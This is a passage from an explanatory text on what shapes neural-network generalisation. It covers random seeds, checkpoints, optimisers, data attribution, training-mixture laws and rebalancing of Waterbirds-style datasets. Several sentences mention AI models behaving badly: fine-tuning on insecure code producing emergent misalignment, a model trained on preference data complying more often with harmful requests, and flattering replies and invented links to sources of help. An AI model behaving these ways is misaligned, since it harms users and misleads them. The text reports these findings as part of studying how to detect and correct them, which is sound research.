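| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
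|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Independent random errors on 50,000 pictures would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 points. That is too small to explain the variation on pixelated pictures, so the runs had learned to handle pixelation differently. Their scores on ordinary pictures gave almost no indication of which runs would do better on pixelated ones.

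The average run lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, but the spread between runs was only 2.4 points. All 50 runs shared most of this loss, so choosing a better seed would have recovered little of it.

Seeds made a bigger difference to gender stereotypes in BERT, an older language model. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times on the same text and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though all the models were pretrained on text with the same stereotypes and were about equally good at the task.

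D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data best. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles, ink may predict the diagnosis better than the skin does, and every accurate model will use it. Structural failures therefore tend to appear in every training run, while underspecification makes models' behaviour vary between runs.

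Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, though. If a network learns to use grass much more easily than cow shape, the models from all 50 seeds may learn the grass rule, even though the photographs fit both. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) therefore trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same cues. In one of their tests, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the pictures. If a developer can produce such models, more than one rule fits the data, even if every seed gives the same rule.

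Small test groups can also make models trained with different random seeds appear to differ. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten classifiers of skin conditions and found that accuracy varied more between models on some skin types than it did overall. Randomly shuffling the skin-type labels often produced as much variation as they had found on the 437 pictures of type II skin, but rarely as much as on the 798 pictures of type IV. Only the type IV result therefore suggests a real difference between the models, and they describe it as exploratory.

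### Changing only the checkpoint

Two checkpoints from one training run can behave very differently, even though they share a seed, an architecture and an optimiser, and the later one has only trained on more of the same data. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, throughout its pretraining in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*. In one test, the prompt contained 32 solved sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence, such as 68 − 62. The model would answer 33 if it continued the pattern and 6 if it did the arithmetic.

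OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and its scores on ordinary tests looked stable throughout.

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the swings. General noise in the testing would also have affected scores on ten common datasets, but those were steady. The probabilities of the right and wrong answers swung too, so the swings were not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, which can exaggerate small changes. One further training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a very large step size, so single updates did not explain them either. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings, but they did not disappear.

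They suggest instead that general methods and shallow patterns compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevails. To test this, they continued training an intermediate checkpoint on different selections from the original data. With a random selection, the model kept switching between arithmetic and the pattern. It kept doing the arithmetic when trained on text from stretches that had favoured arithmetic in the original run, and kept following the pattern when trained on text from stretches that had favoured the pattern. They describe the experiment as small and preliminary, and it covers only one test.

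If the explanation is right, the behaviour comes from an interaction between data and learner. The original run drew its data at random from one shuffled collection, so the overall proportions did not change between checkpoints. Model size also mattered. Throughout pretraining, a version with 7 billion weights stayed near 0% on a similar test, which involved counting letters after seeing examples that all had the same answer.

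A developer should therefore test several neighbouring checkpoints before concluding that a change to the data changed the model's behaviour. If someone had removed a set of documents at 2.17 trillion tokens and tested the model at 2.19 trillion, the fall from 81% to 0% would have looked like a result of the removal.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the results of later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to checkpoints taken at 4.5 and 4.9 trillion tokens, chosen because the earlier one had done well on their tests and the later one badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a graduate-level science test, and the later one scored 29.8%. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, made some checkpoints behave worse in general and others slightly better.

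### Changing the optimiser or the architecture

Replacing the optimiser changes which solutions the learner tends to find without changing the data. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change a little.

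One analysis uses a simplified attention model that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. With gradient descent, learning a pattern of strength λ takes a time roughly proportional to 1/λ², so a pattern half as strong takes about four times as long. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) slows the learning of every pattern but divides the total time more evenly between them. The entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the total time spent on pattern i, measures this evenness, and a higher entropy means a weaker simplicity bias. If two patterns take 80% and 20% of the time, the entropy is 0.72 bits, and if they take 70% and 30%, it is 0.88 bits.

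Changing the data had a similar effect to using SAM. When Gangavarapu and colleagues kept gradient descent but repeated the examples that the model learned late, the model learned the patterns at a more even pace and had a lower test loss.

They then tried the data change on four language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion weights. They used a much smaller model to pick out the hardest 38% of about 262,000 mathematics examples, based on how its loss changed early in training. Repeating these examples improved the average mathematics score of all four models, by up to 18% in relative terms, and the method worked with two optimisers. In a further comparison, repeating random examples made little difference and repeating easy ones lowered scores, so extra training does not explain the gain.

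SAM needed too much compute for a full comparison on language models. On the largest model, a version of SAM took about six times as long as the usual optimiser, and the researchers stopped the run before it finished. Their evidence that the two changes have the same effect therefore comes mainly from the simplified model. The result still illustrates that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the data were at fault. Here the weakness came from the optimiser's bias towards easy patterns, and extra copies of the hard examples compensated for it.

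Architecture and data can also substitute for each other. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) trained image models on computer-generated scenes of animals against backgrounds, leaving out some pairings of animal and background. With labelled data and no pretraining, the models were right on at least 99.8% of new pictures with familiar pairings but fewer than 1% of those with unfamiliar ones. A model trained without labels was right on 7.9% of the unfamiliar pairings. A picture counted as correct only if the model identified everything in it, so the models may still have recognised parts of the pictures they got wrong. Scores on unfamiliar pairs of animals were at least 96%, probably because the animals never overlapped.

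One remedy was more data. Models built on a pretrained image network did better on the unfamiliar pairings, and the improvement generally grew with the scale of the pretraining. For the other remedy, a built-in bias, Brady and colleagues added a decoder, a network that draws a picture from separate descriptions of its parts, and designed it so that the parts interact as little as possible. They used it to draw the missing combinations, then trained the recognition network on the drawings. Accuracy rose considerably without extra pictures from outside.

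Large-scale pretraining can therefore replace a built-in bias, but it requires more data. The decoder could not draw new combinations of animal and texture, and nobody has shown that the method works on ordinary photographs.

### Changing only the data

In the grammar experiment, Qin and colleagues kept the network, the 50 seeds and the training questions the same. They changed only the statements that the model repeated in a second task. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause interrupting the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

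Without centre-embedded statements in the training data, none of the models trained from 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all the statements they were trained to repeat were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured that rule. Every model scored 100% on the ordinary test in both cases.

The questions were identical, so an audit of the questions alone would have missed the cause. Qin and colleagues explain the effect by the distance between a subject and its verb. The two are close together in right-branching sentences, so a model can predict the verb from the words just before it. An interrupting clause separates them by a varying number of words, so tracking the sentence's structure becomes more efficient. This fits the description-length account, in which a complex rule becomes worth learning once it shortens the description of the examples enough to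 offset its own length.

When the training data was mixed, runs with different random seeds generalised differently. With one right-branching statement for every nine centre-embedded ones, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100%, some settled on the linear rule and scored 0%, and some kept switching between the two. Averaging these scores would be misleading, because if half the runs score 100% and half score 0%, the average is 50%, which none of them scored.

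To measure the switching, Qin and colleagues used total variation, the average size of the change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁|

where Aₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t and T is the number of changes. A run that stays at 0% or at 100% has a total variation of zero. For the three OLMo3-32B scores of 81%, 0% and 81.7%, it is about 81 points.

The variety of sentence structures mattered as well as the mixture. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than about five structures, the models memorised those statements and did not apply either rule consistently to new ones. With roughly 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

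Disagreement between seeds can therefore come from the data. A developer who sees it might add more varied examples, or more examples that favour the wanted rule, instead of training many models and keeping the best. These networks were small and had a vocabulary of 72 words, so the numbers will not carry over to large language models.

### What each pattern of results implies

| Result | Most likely explanation |
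|---|---|
| Different seeds and different kinds of learner all behave alike, and new data change the behaviour | The data |
| Seeds of one learner disagree | The data leave the choice open or support competing rules |
| Seeds agree, but another architecture or optimiser behaves differently on the same data | The learner's inductive bias |
| A change of data works for one learner and not for another | An interaction between data and learner |
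| Neighbouring checkpoints disagree | One measurement is not representative, so the other comparisons need several checkpoints |
| No change makes a difference | The changes were too small, the behaviour comes from an earlier training stage, or the test measures something else |

To detect an interaction, a developer needs at least two learners and two datasets, in all four combinations. Suppose these are the error rates on cows on beaches (the numbers are invented):

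| | Original photographs | Counterexamples added |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 20% |
| Network B | 20% | 15% |

Adding counterexamples removes 40 points of error for network A and 5 for network B. Replacing A with B removes 40 points on the original photographs and 5 on the new ones. An experimenter would blame the data after testing only the top row, or the network after testing only the left-hand column. We can't attribute a fixed share of A's 60% error to the data, because the effect of each change depends on whether the other has already been made. Each cell should be an average over several seeds, or chance could produce the same pattern.

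### Tracing the behaviour to particular examples

The most direct way to test whether certain examples cause a behaviour is to retrain without them, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia and O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. This works when researchers already suspect a particular group of documents. Testing each example separately would take as many training runs as there are examples. It can also miss a cause, because if either of two documents is enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one changes nothing.

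An alternative is to train models on many random subsets of the data and work out statistically how much each example contributes. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, describe the usual assumption, which is that contributions add up:

predicted loss on test input z = Σ τᵢ(z), summed over the examples i in the subset

Here τᵢ(z) is the estimated effect of including example i. The sum can combine the effects of many examples, but it can't represent two examples that are each useful only when the other is absent.

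Influence functions avoid most of the retraining. They use calculus to estimate what would happen if one of the n training examples were missing:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The vector gᵢ shows how the loss on training example i changes with each weight, and gₜ does the same for the test input. The matrix H describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means example i was helping the model on the test input. The estimate assumes removing an example moves the weights only slightly, so it is less reliable for large groups of examples or for a model that could switch to a different rule. For a large network, H is too big to compute exactly, so practical methods approximate it.

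Khaddaj and colleagues tested one such method, TRAK, on image classifiers. They trained models on random subsets of the data and measured how well TRAK's predictions ranked the actual losses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The best score on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, was about 0.21. They attribute the low score to the method's approximations and to the randomness of training, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. TRAK's top-ranked examples are therefore only possible causes, and confirming them still requires retraining.

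Developers often save money by tracing with a much smaller proxy model. In the ImageNet test, using proxies up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the score only from 0.21 to 0.19. Khaddaj and colleagues also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets. The datasets generally ranked in much the same order for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, though the smaller models were trained with 175 times less computing power. This held even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses, because their loss still varied with the training data.

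Proxies that used 370 times less computing power became unreliable on two of the six tests, which were question-answering datasets. Proxies that predicted well on average could still predict poorly for individual questions. When the researchers used proxies to choose training data for the larger model, the benefit began to shrink even when the proxy used only four times less computing power. A proxy is also a different learner, so it may not have the behaviour under investigation. The smaller OLMo3 model, for example, hardly ever left the patterns that the larger one switched in and out of.

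Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to find the cause before training. Their method, developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They ran it on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers in which one answer is preferred to the other. For a group of similar examples B and a group of related features R, they computed

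Δ = (average of u inside B) − (average of u outside B)

where u is how much more often the features in R appear in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the average outside B corrects for general differences, such as preferred answers being longer.

The researchers then trained a model on the pairs and compared the predicted changes with the actual ones. The predictions explained 90% of the variation for features across the whole dataset and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures give little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for inputs unlike the training data. But the method also revealed that many preferred answers complied with harmful requests, and the trained model complied more often than before on separate safety tests.

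Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a test of its method on a behaviour with a known cause. The researchers added mentions of goblins to a small part of the training data, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half its answers. The method identified the problem, and several corrections greatly reduced it.

Correcting faults that nobody had planted was harder. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattering replies to speculative physics and invented links to sources of help. Their best corrections reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Another of the behaviours was writing fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond. The model still showed some tendency to write it after the researchers filtered out the matching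 preference pairs. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data from the previous stage. The preference pairs had probably strengthened a tendency the model already had, so removing them couldn't eliminate it.

### Is the dataset nearly everything?

James Betker, then an engineer at OpenAI, argued in his 2023 essay *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* that the data almost entirely determine how a model behaves. He had trained many generative models and found that different designs, trained for long enough on the same data, produced much the same results. In his view, the architecture and optimiser mainly affect how much computing power it takes to reach those results.

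Sara Hooker had argued against a similar view in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021). She pointed out that developers can rarely remove every skew from a dataset, often because nobody has recorded the attributes that matter. Design choices also affect some groups more than others. For example, compressing a model may barely change its overall accuracy but make it much worse on rare cases.

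The evidence supports Betker's claim mainly for inputs like the training data. Qin and colleagues' models all scored 100% on the ordinary test, and Khaddaj and colleagues' small and large models mostly responded to changes in the data in the same way. The evidence for Betker's claim is much weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where Qin and colleagues' models scored anywhere from 0% to 100% after training on the same mixed data. Hooker's objection applies even to familiar inputs, because a good overall score can hide a large loss for a small group.

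Teney and colleagues add that a dataset may not contain the information needed to choose a rule, as with the cows on grass and goats on sand. A general preference for shape would not settle every such case, since colour may be the better cue for traffic signs. Teney and colleagues accept that counterexamples or pictures from several environments can supply the missing information, but they doubt that scaling up data and models alone would. Brady and colleagues' results with pretrained networks suggest that scaling sometimes can, perhaps because large collections include many of the missing contexts.

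Goodfire takes a position close to Betker's, that the data limit what a model can achieve and everything else determines how close it gets to that limit. This is a reasonable description of a single ability, such as recognising animals correctly, but it doesn't fit a choice between rules. The linear and hierarchical models had both reached the limit on their training questions but gave different answers about the unicorn who doesn't sing.

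## Choosing the proportions of a training mixture

A language model's data mixture is the share of its training run that goes to each source, such as web text, code, mathematics or a particular language. Changing the mixture is the coarsest way to change what the model learns. Training a full-size model on every plausible mixture would cost too much, so developers train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss from the shares, find the shares with the lowest predicted loss, and check the result on a larger model.

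### From small runs to a mixture

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe a procedure they developed for the Olmo 3 models. In one test they divided web text into 24 topics and had to decide how much of each to use. Their small models had 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens each, every model on a different random mixture. They scored the models on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common sense, counting the bits a model needed to encode the correct answer per byte of text. They then fitted a law for each task i:

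Lᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ₁p₁ + Aᵢ₂p₂ + … + Aᵢₘpₘ)

Here m is the number of sources and pⱼ is the share of source j, with the shares adding up to 1. Lᵢ is the predicted loss on task i, and cᵢ is the part of it that no mixture can remove. Aᵢⱼ measures the effect of source j on task i, and the lower it is relative to the other sources' values, the more source j helps. Each law has m + 1 unknowns, so fitting it takes at least m + 1 small models. Three times as many proved to be enough, which is 75 models for 24 topics. If compute is proportional to weights times tokens, training all 75 takes about 7% as much compute as training one model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens.

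Suppose there are only two sources, web text and code, and the fitted laws are these (the numbers are invented):

loss on code = 0.6 + exp(0.3·web − 1.5·code)

loss on web text = 2.0 + exp(−0.9·web + 0.3·code)

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% weight on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.95 | 2.41 | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| 25% | 1.46 | 2.55 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
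| 50% | 1.15 | 2.74 | 1.94 | 2.26 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 3.00 | 1.97 | 2.38 |

With equal weights, the best share of code is about 54%. If the developer gives web text 70% of the weight, the best share of code falls to about 25%. The fitted laws are the same in both cases, so the developer still has to decide what the model is for.

Chen and colleagues minimise a slightly more cautious quantity than the plain average:

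(1/n) Σ Lᵢ(p) + λ·KL(p‖q), subject to pⱼ ≤ k·Nⱼ/R

Here n is the number of tasks, and q is the natural proportions, in which each source's share is proportional to its size. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the mixture departs from q, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalises that departure. In the cap on each share, Nⱼ is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the length of the run in tokens, and k is the most times a token may repeat. Without the penalty, the chosen mixture had a lower predicted loss, but the billion-weight model trained on it did worse, probably because an exact search for the minimum favours mixtures whose loss the imperfect formula underestimates.

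The final check used billion-weight models and 64 sources and topics. The best mixture performed 12% better than the natural proportions and matched their final performance in about a third of the training steps. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes applying the method to whole sources, to topics within web pages and PDFs, and to programming languages. The PDFs were ready much later, so the developers kept the proportions they had already worked out among the other sources and searched only for those that the PDFs affected.

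### Competition for capacity

Mixing laws are curves that happen to fit. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why the loss in one domain depends on the shares of all the others. They treat each domain as a list of skills that runs from common to rare. All domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, while the rare ones belong to a single domain. A model has room for N skills, and training fills that room with whichever skills reduce the total loss most:

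minimise Σ pᵢ·cᵢ·xᵢ^(−bᵢ), subject to Σ (xᵢ − H) ≤ N − H

In this formula, xᵢ is the number of skills from domain i that the model learns, and H is the number of shared skills. The constant cᵢ is the loss from an unlearned skill, and bᵢ sets how quickly the loss falls as the model learns more skills.

As an example of this competition, suppose there are two domains with b = c = 1, ignoring the shared skills. The model then divides its capacity in proportion to the square roots of the domains' shares. At shares of 90% and 10%, the ratio is 3 to 1, so the smaller domain gets a quarter of the capacity. Doubling its share to 20% raises its capacity to a third of the total. This reduces the smaller domain's avoidable loss by 25% and increases the larger domain's by 12.5%.

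If capacity were the only consideration, the best training shares would simply equal the weights that the developer gives the domains, because training would already be minimising the right sum. In practice the best shares are often different. Dai and Zheng explain this with a second cost, the error that remains when a model has seen too few examples of a skill it has room for:

Lᵢ = cᵢ·xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Bᵢ·(D·pᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

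D is the number of training tokens, so D·pᵢ is the number from domain i. Bᵢ describes how large this error is, aᵢ describes how fast it shrinks, and Eᵢ is the irreducible loss. A domain that is hard to learn should therefore get more than its target weight.

For 64 models with a billion weights each, trained on mixtures of 17 domains, the formula predicted losses with an average error of 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier law. It used 85 fitted numbers, while the earlier law used 595. Dai and Zheng also fitted the formula to models with 122 million weights and used it to choose a mixture for a billion-weight model. The result matched that of a law fitted partly on billion-weight models. Real domains surely share some rare skills as well, but in simulations the error stayed low when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped. The theory covers only loss on the domains in the mixture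 and does not yet cover tasks from outside it.

### Thresholds

Competition for capacity can also keep a model from learning much from a source until that source's share of the data passes a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, wrote hundreds of thousands of artificial biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with web text. A model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of its data, but its accuracy began to climb above 30%. A model with 410 million weights and four times as many biographies to learn had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of its data and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

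More training did not help much. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

The explanation is that a unit of capacity spent on the biographies reduces the loss by an amount proportional to their share. Below the threshold, the same unit reduces the loss more if the model spends it on web text. Every biography is equally common, so they all become worth learning at about the same point. The point depends on model size M, because a larger model has already learned the more valuable parts of the web text:

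threshold frequency of a fact ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Here α is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as model size grows. The theory predicted a total exponent of 1.28. The measured value was 1.15, so a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

One remedy is to discard some of the biographies, so that the remaining ones appear more often within the same total share. In a test with the 410-million-weight model, keeping a quarter of them raised accuracy from near zero to 24%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Restating facts compactly works the same way, because more of them fit in the same number of tokens. On real Wikipedia biographies, this increased the number of facts learned by up to twentyfold.

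Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less visible in ordinary collections, where facts differ in frequency and difficulty. Many separate thresholds could add up to the gradual rise in accuracy with frequency that Kandpal and colleagues found. But thresholds are still a serious problem when small models are used to choose a mixture, because a small model may gain nothing from a source that a large one would learn well. The fitted law would then give that source too small a share.

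### Mixtures for larger models

Some mixing laws treat model size as a separate term added to the effect of the mixture. Such a term makes no difference when one searches for the best shares, so the law recommends the same mixture for every size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, combine the two instead:

L(p, M) = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (sᵢ^αᵢ · M^βᵢ), where sᵢ = Σⱼ tᵢⱼ·pⱼ

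The sum runs over hidden components of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning, which may not match the sources. The number tᵢⱼ is the proportion of component i in source j, so sᵢ is that component's share of the whole mixture. M is model size, and C, Kᵢ, αᵢ and βᵢ are fitted constants. Another formula then converts predicted losses into predicted test scores.

They fitted the law on models with up to 7 billion weights and tested it on one with 55 billion. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token (150 million and 1.2 billion respectively). The data were intended for midtraining and consisted of English, Chinese, code, mathematics and a collection rich in knowledge. The resulting mixture averaged 53.2%, compared with 52.6% for the best earlier law and 49.6% for the best of many hand-designed recipes tried on the large model itself. The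 lead over the earlier law is small enough that another seed might reverse it, and on one set of mathematics problems the new mixture scored lower, at 37.2% compared with 39.9%.

How the mixture changes with model size may be more useful than the scores. For larger models, the law's mixture contained more of the knowledge collection and less mathematics and code. That fits the threshold results, in which larger models could use facts that smaller ones did not.

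### Repeating a scarce source

A share also determines how often the model sees each document:

repetitions = share × tokens in the run ÷ tokens in the source

If a source of 1 billion tokens makes up 15% of a 100-billion-token run, the model trains on it 0.15 × 100 ÷ 1 = 15 times. A common rule of thumb is a limit of about four passes. It comes from experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated the whole training set, and the *Olmix* tests used the same limit.

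Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found that a scarce source can be repeated many more times when the rest of the mixture is fresh. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million weights, pairing a limited amount of German, for instance, with unlimited English. Loss on the scarce source was often lowest at 15 to 20 repetitions. The 15 passes in the example are therefore reasonable, but they won't suit every run. The best number rose with the length of the run and fell with the size of the model. In mixtures with two scarce sources, it also depended on the size of those sources, and was about 30 for small versions and under 7 for versions 25 times as large.

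Their law counts repeated tokens at a discount. A source of U tokens seen r times is worth

U·(1 + r₁·(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

tokens of fresh data from that source, where r₁ is a fitted constant. If r₁ were 10, then 15 passes over 1 billion tokens would be worth about 8.5 billion fresh ones, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 billion. The English text never reaches such a ceiling, which is why mixed training tolerates more repetition.

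The developer may also be able to enlarge the source by accepting slightly worse documents. When Sedova and colleagues filtered web text for quality, training on the top 1% alone gave a loss of 2.80 after 30 billion tokens, while a broader selection that extended to the top 10% gave 2.33.

These optima minimise loss on the scarce source alone, so a developer who also cares about English would choose fewer repetitions. Even for this purpose, the law is a rough guide. In the median case, following its recommended share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by trial, while following a law that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

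### What code does to other abilities

Developers include code in training data partly because they believe it improves reasoning in general. Comparing existing models can't settle whether it does, because those models also differ in many other ways. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) trained their own models, each with about 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for every mixture.

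The researchers varied the amount of code in two ways. In the competitive design, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens in total, so more code meant less English. In the additive design, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of English, plus the code. At 50% code, a competitive model was trained on 66 billion tokens each of English and code, and an additive model on 132 billion of each. Adding code also made training longer, so the researchers compared the additive models with English-only models trained on the same total number of tokens.

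Code helped with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. One task was to turn sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical expressions. The hardest test sentences used familiar structures in new positions, for example attaching "on the mat" to the subject when fine-tuning had attached such phrases only to objects. On an easier format of this task, the fitted line rose by about 15 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive design, and by slightly more in the additive one. In the original format, accuracy on these sentences stayed near zero. The models improved at working out which word filled which role, not at producing tidier output, since they balanced their brackets about equally well with or without code.

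Arithmetic improved too, especially with longer numbers, although in the competitive design it peaked at 40% to 50% code. Several tasks that depend on ordinary language or knowledge got worse:

- turning active English sentences into passive ones
- finding the shared meaning in words such as "pyre" and "antipyretic"
- recognising that "sharks never attack anybody" means "no" as an answer to "aren't you afraid?"
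- answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has

These losses also appeared in the additive design, where the models had seen no less English, so a lack of English text can't fully explain them. Competition for capacity is a plausible explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest another, which could also be true, that code weakens preferences that help a model learn linguistic structure.

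Across the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code significantly widened the spread of results and raised the best ones, but the average did not change significantly. The claim that code improves reasoning is therefore too broad. The models were also small and had not been post-trained, and post-training might recover some of the performance they lost.

### When mixing laws mislead

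Small models are useful for choosing a large model's mixture only if the mixtures rank in the same order at both sizes. In the *Olmix* tests, rankings from models with 30 million weights had a correlation of 0.90 with those from models with a billion, but the correlation was only 0.73 for models with 1 million. The length of the run matters as well. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows cases in which the order of importance of several sources reversed with ten times as much data. Curves fitted to the shorter runs also failed to predict the later losses on two sources, Stack Exchange and Hacker News. As with the proxies for tracing behaviour to examples, good agreement on average doesn't guarantee an accurate result for any one source.

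An elaborate method of choosing a mixture may not beat giving every source an equal share. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods against equal shares, using models with 160 million weights. None of the existing methods did better on all six collections of sources. The table shows the change in average perplexity relative to equal shares for two of the existing methods and for the researchers' own method, also called Aioli. Negative numbers are improvements.

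| Sources | Fitted exponential law | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| GitHub, C4 | −0.11 | +5.30 | −0.34 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | −0.64 | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | +0.24 | +6.90 | −0.20 |
| All seven sources | +1.64 | +0.70 | −0.24 |

DoReMi uses a trial run to shift weight towards sources on which the model lags behind a reference model. Aioli adjusts the shares during the main run, based on how the losses have just responded. An exponential law relating loss to the shares explained 99% of the variation in loss when it was fitted to enough full-length runs. The form of the law was therefore sound, but earlier methods had set its constants, or those of similar laws, inaccurately. When the exponential law was fitted only to short trial runs, the resulting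 mixture gave a perplexity of 37.7 across all seven sources, worse than the 26.4 from equal shares.

Equal shares had an advantage in this comparison because the score weighted every source equally. Dai and Zheng's capacity argument implies that equal shares should be close to the best mixture under such a score. Their own mixtures did beat equal shares in later tests. The 12% gain in *Olmix* was over natural proportions, which are often easier to beat. A developer should compare a proposed mixture with both equal shares and natural proportions.

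Even an accurate law predicts only the scores it was fitted to, and a lower loss doesn't show which rule a model has learned, as Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment showed. A developer could also fit the law to scores on a test where the rules give different answers. But the law gives one prediction for each mixture, and that prediction changes smoothly with the proportions, while models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds can learn different rules. The developer would therefore have to train models with several seeds on each candidate mixture and count how many learned the wanted rule.

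## Rebalancing data to remove a misleading correlation

Changing how much data comes from each source can't remove a misleading correlation inside a source, such as the one between cows and grass. To remove it, a developer has to change how often the label and the cue occur together. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the usual test case, a dataset called Waterbirds, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds in forests.

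Each combination of bird and background is a group. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the group sizes, and the last column shows the weight that would give every group equal influence on training:

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.4 |
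| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.1 |

The formula is

weight = n / (number of groups × group size)

With n = 4,795 pictures, each picture in the largest group (landbirds on land) gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) ≈ 0.34, and each picture in the smallest (waterbirds on land) gets 4,795 / (4 × 56) ≈ 21.4. A mistake on a waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 mistakes on landbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the pictures correctly, so its error rate is 5% without the weights and 50% with them.

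### Adding, discarding or reweighting pictures

A developer could collect counterexamples until each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds, but this would take 3,314 more pictures of landbirds on water and 1,001 more of waterbirds on land, almost doubling the dataset. The developer would have to know that the background is the problem, but wouldn't need an exact background label for every existing picture.

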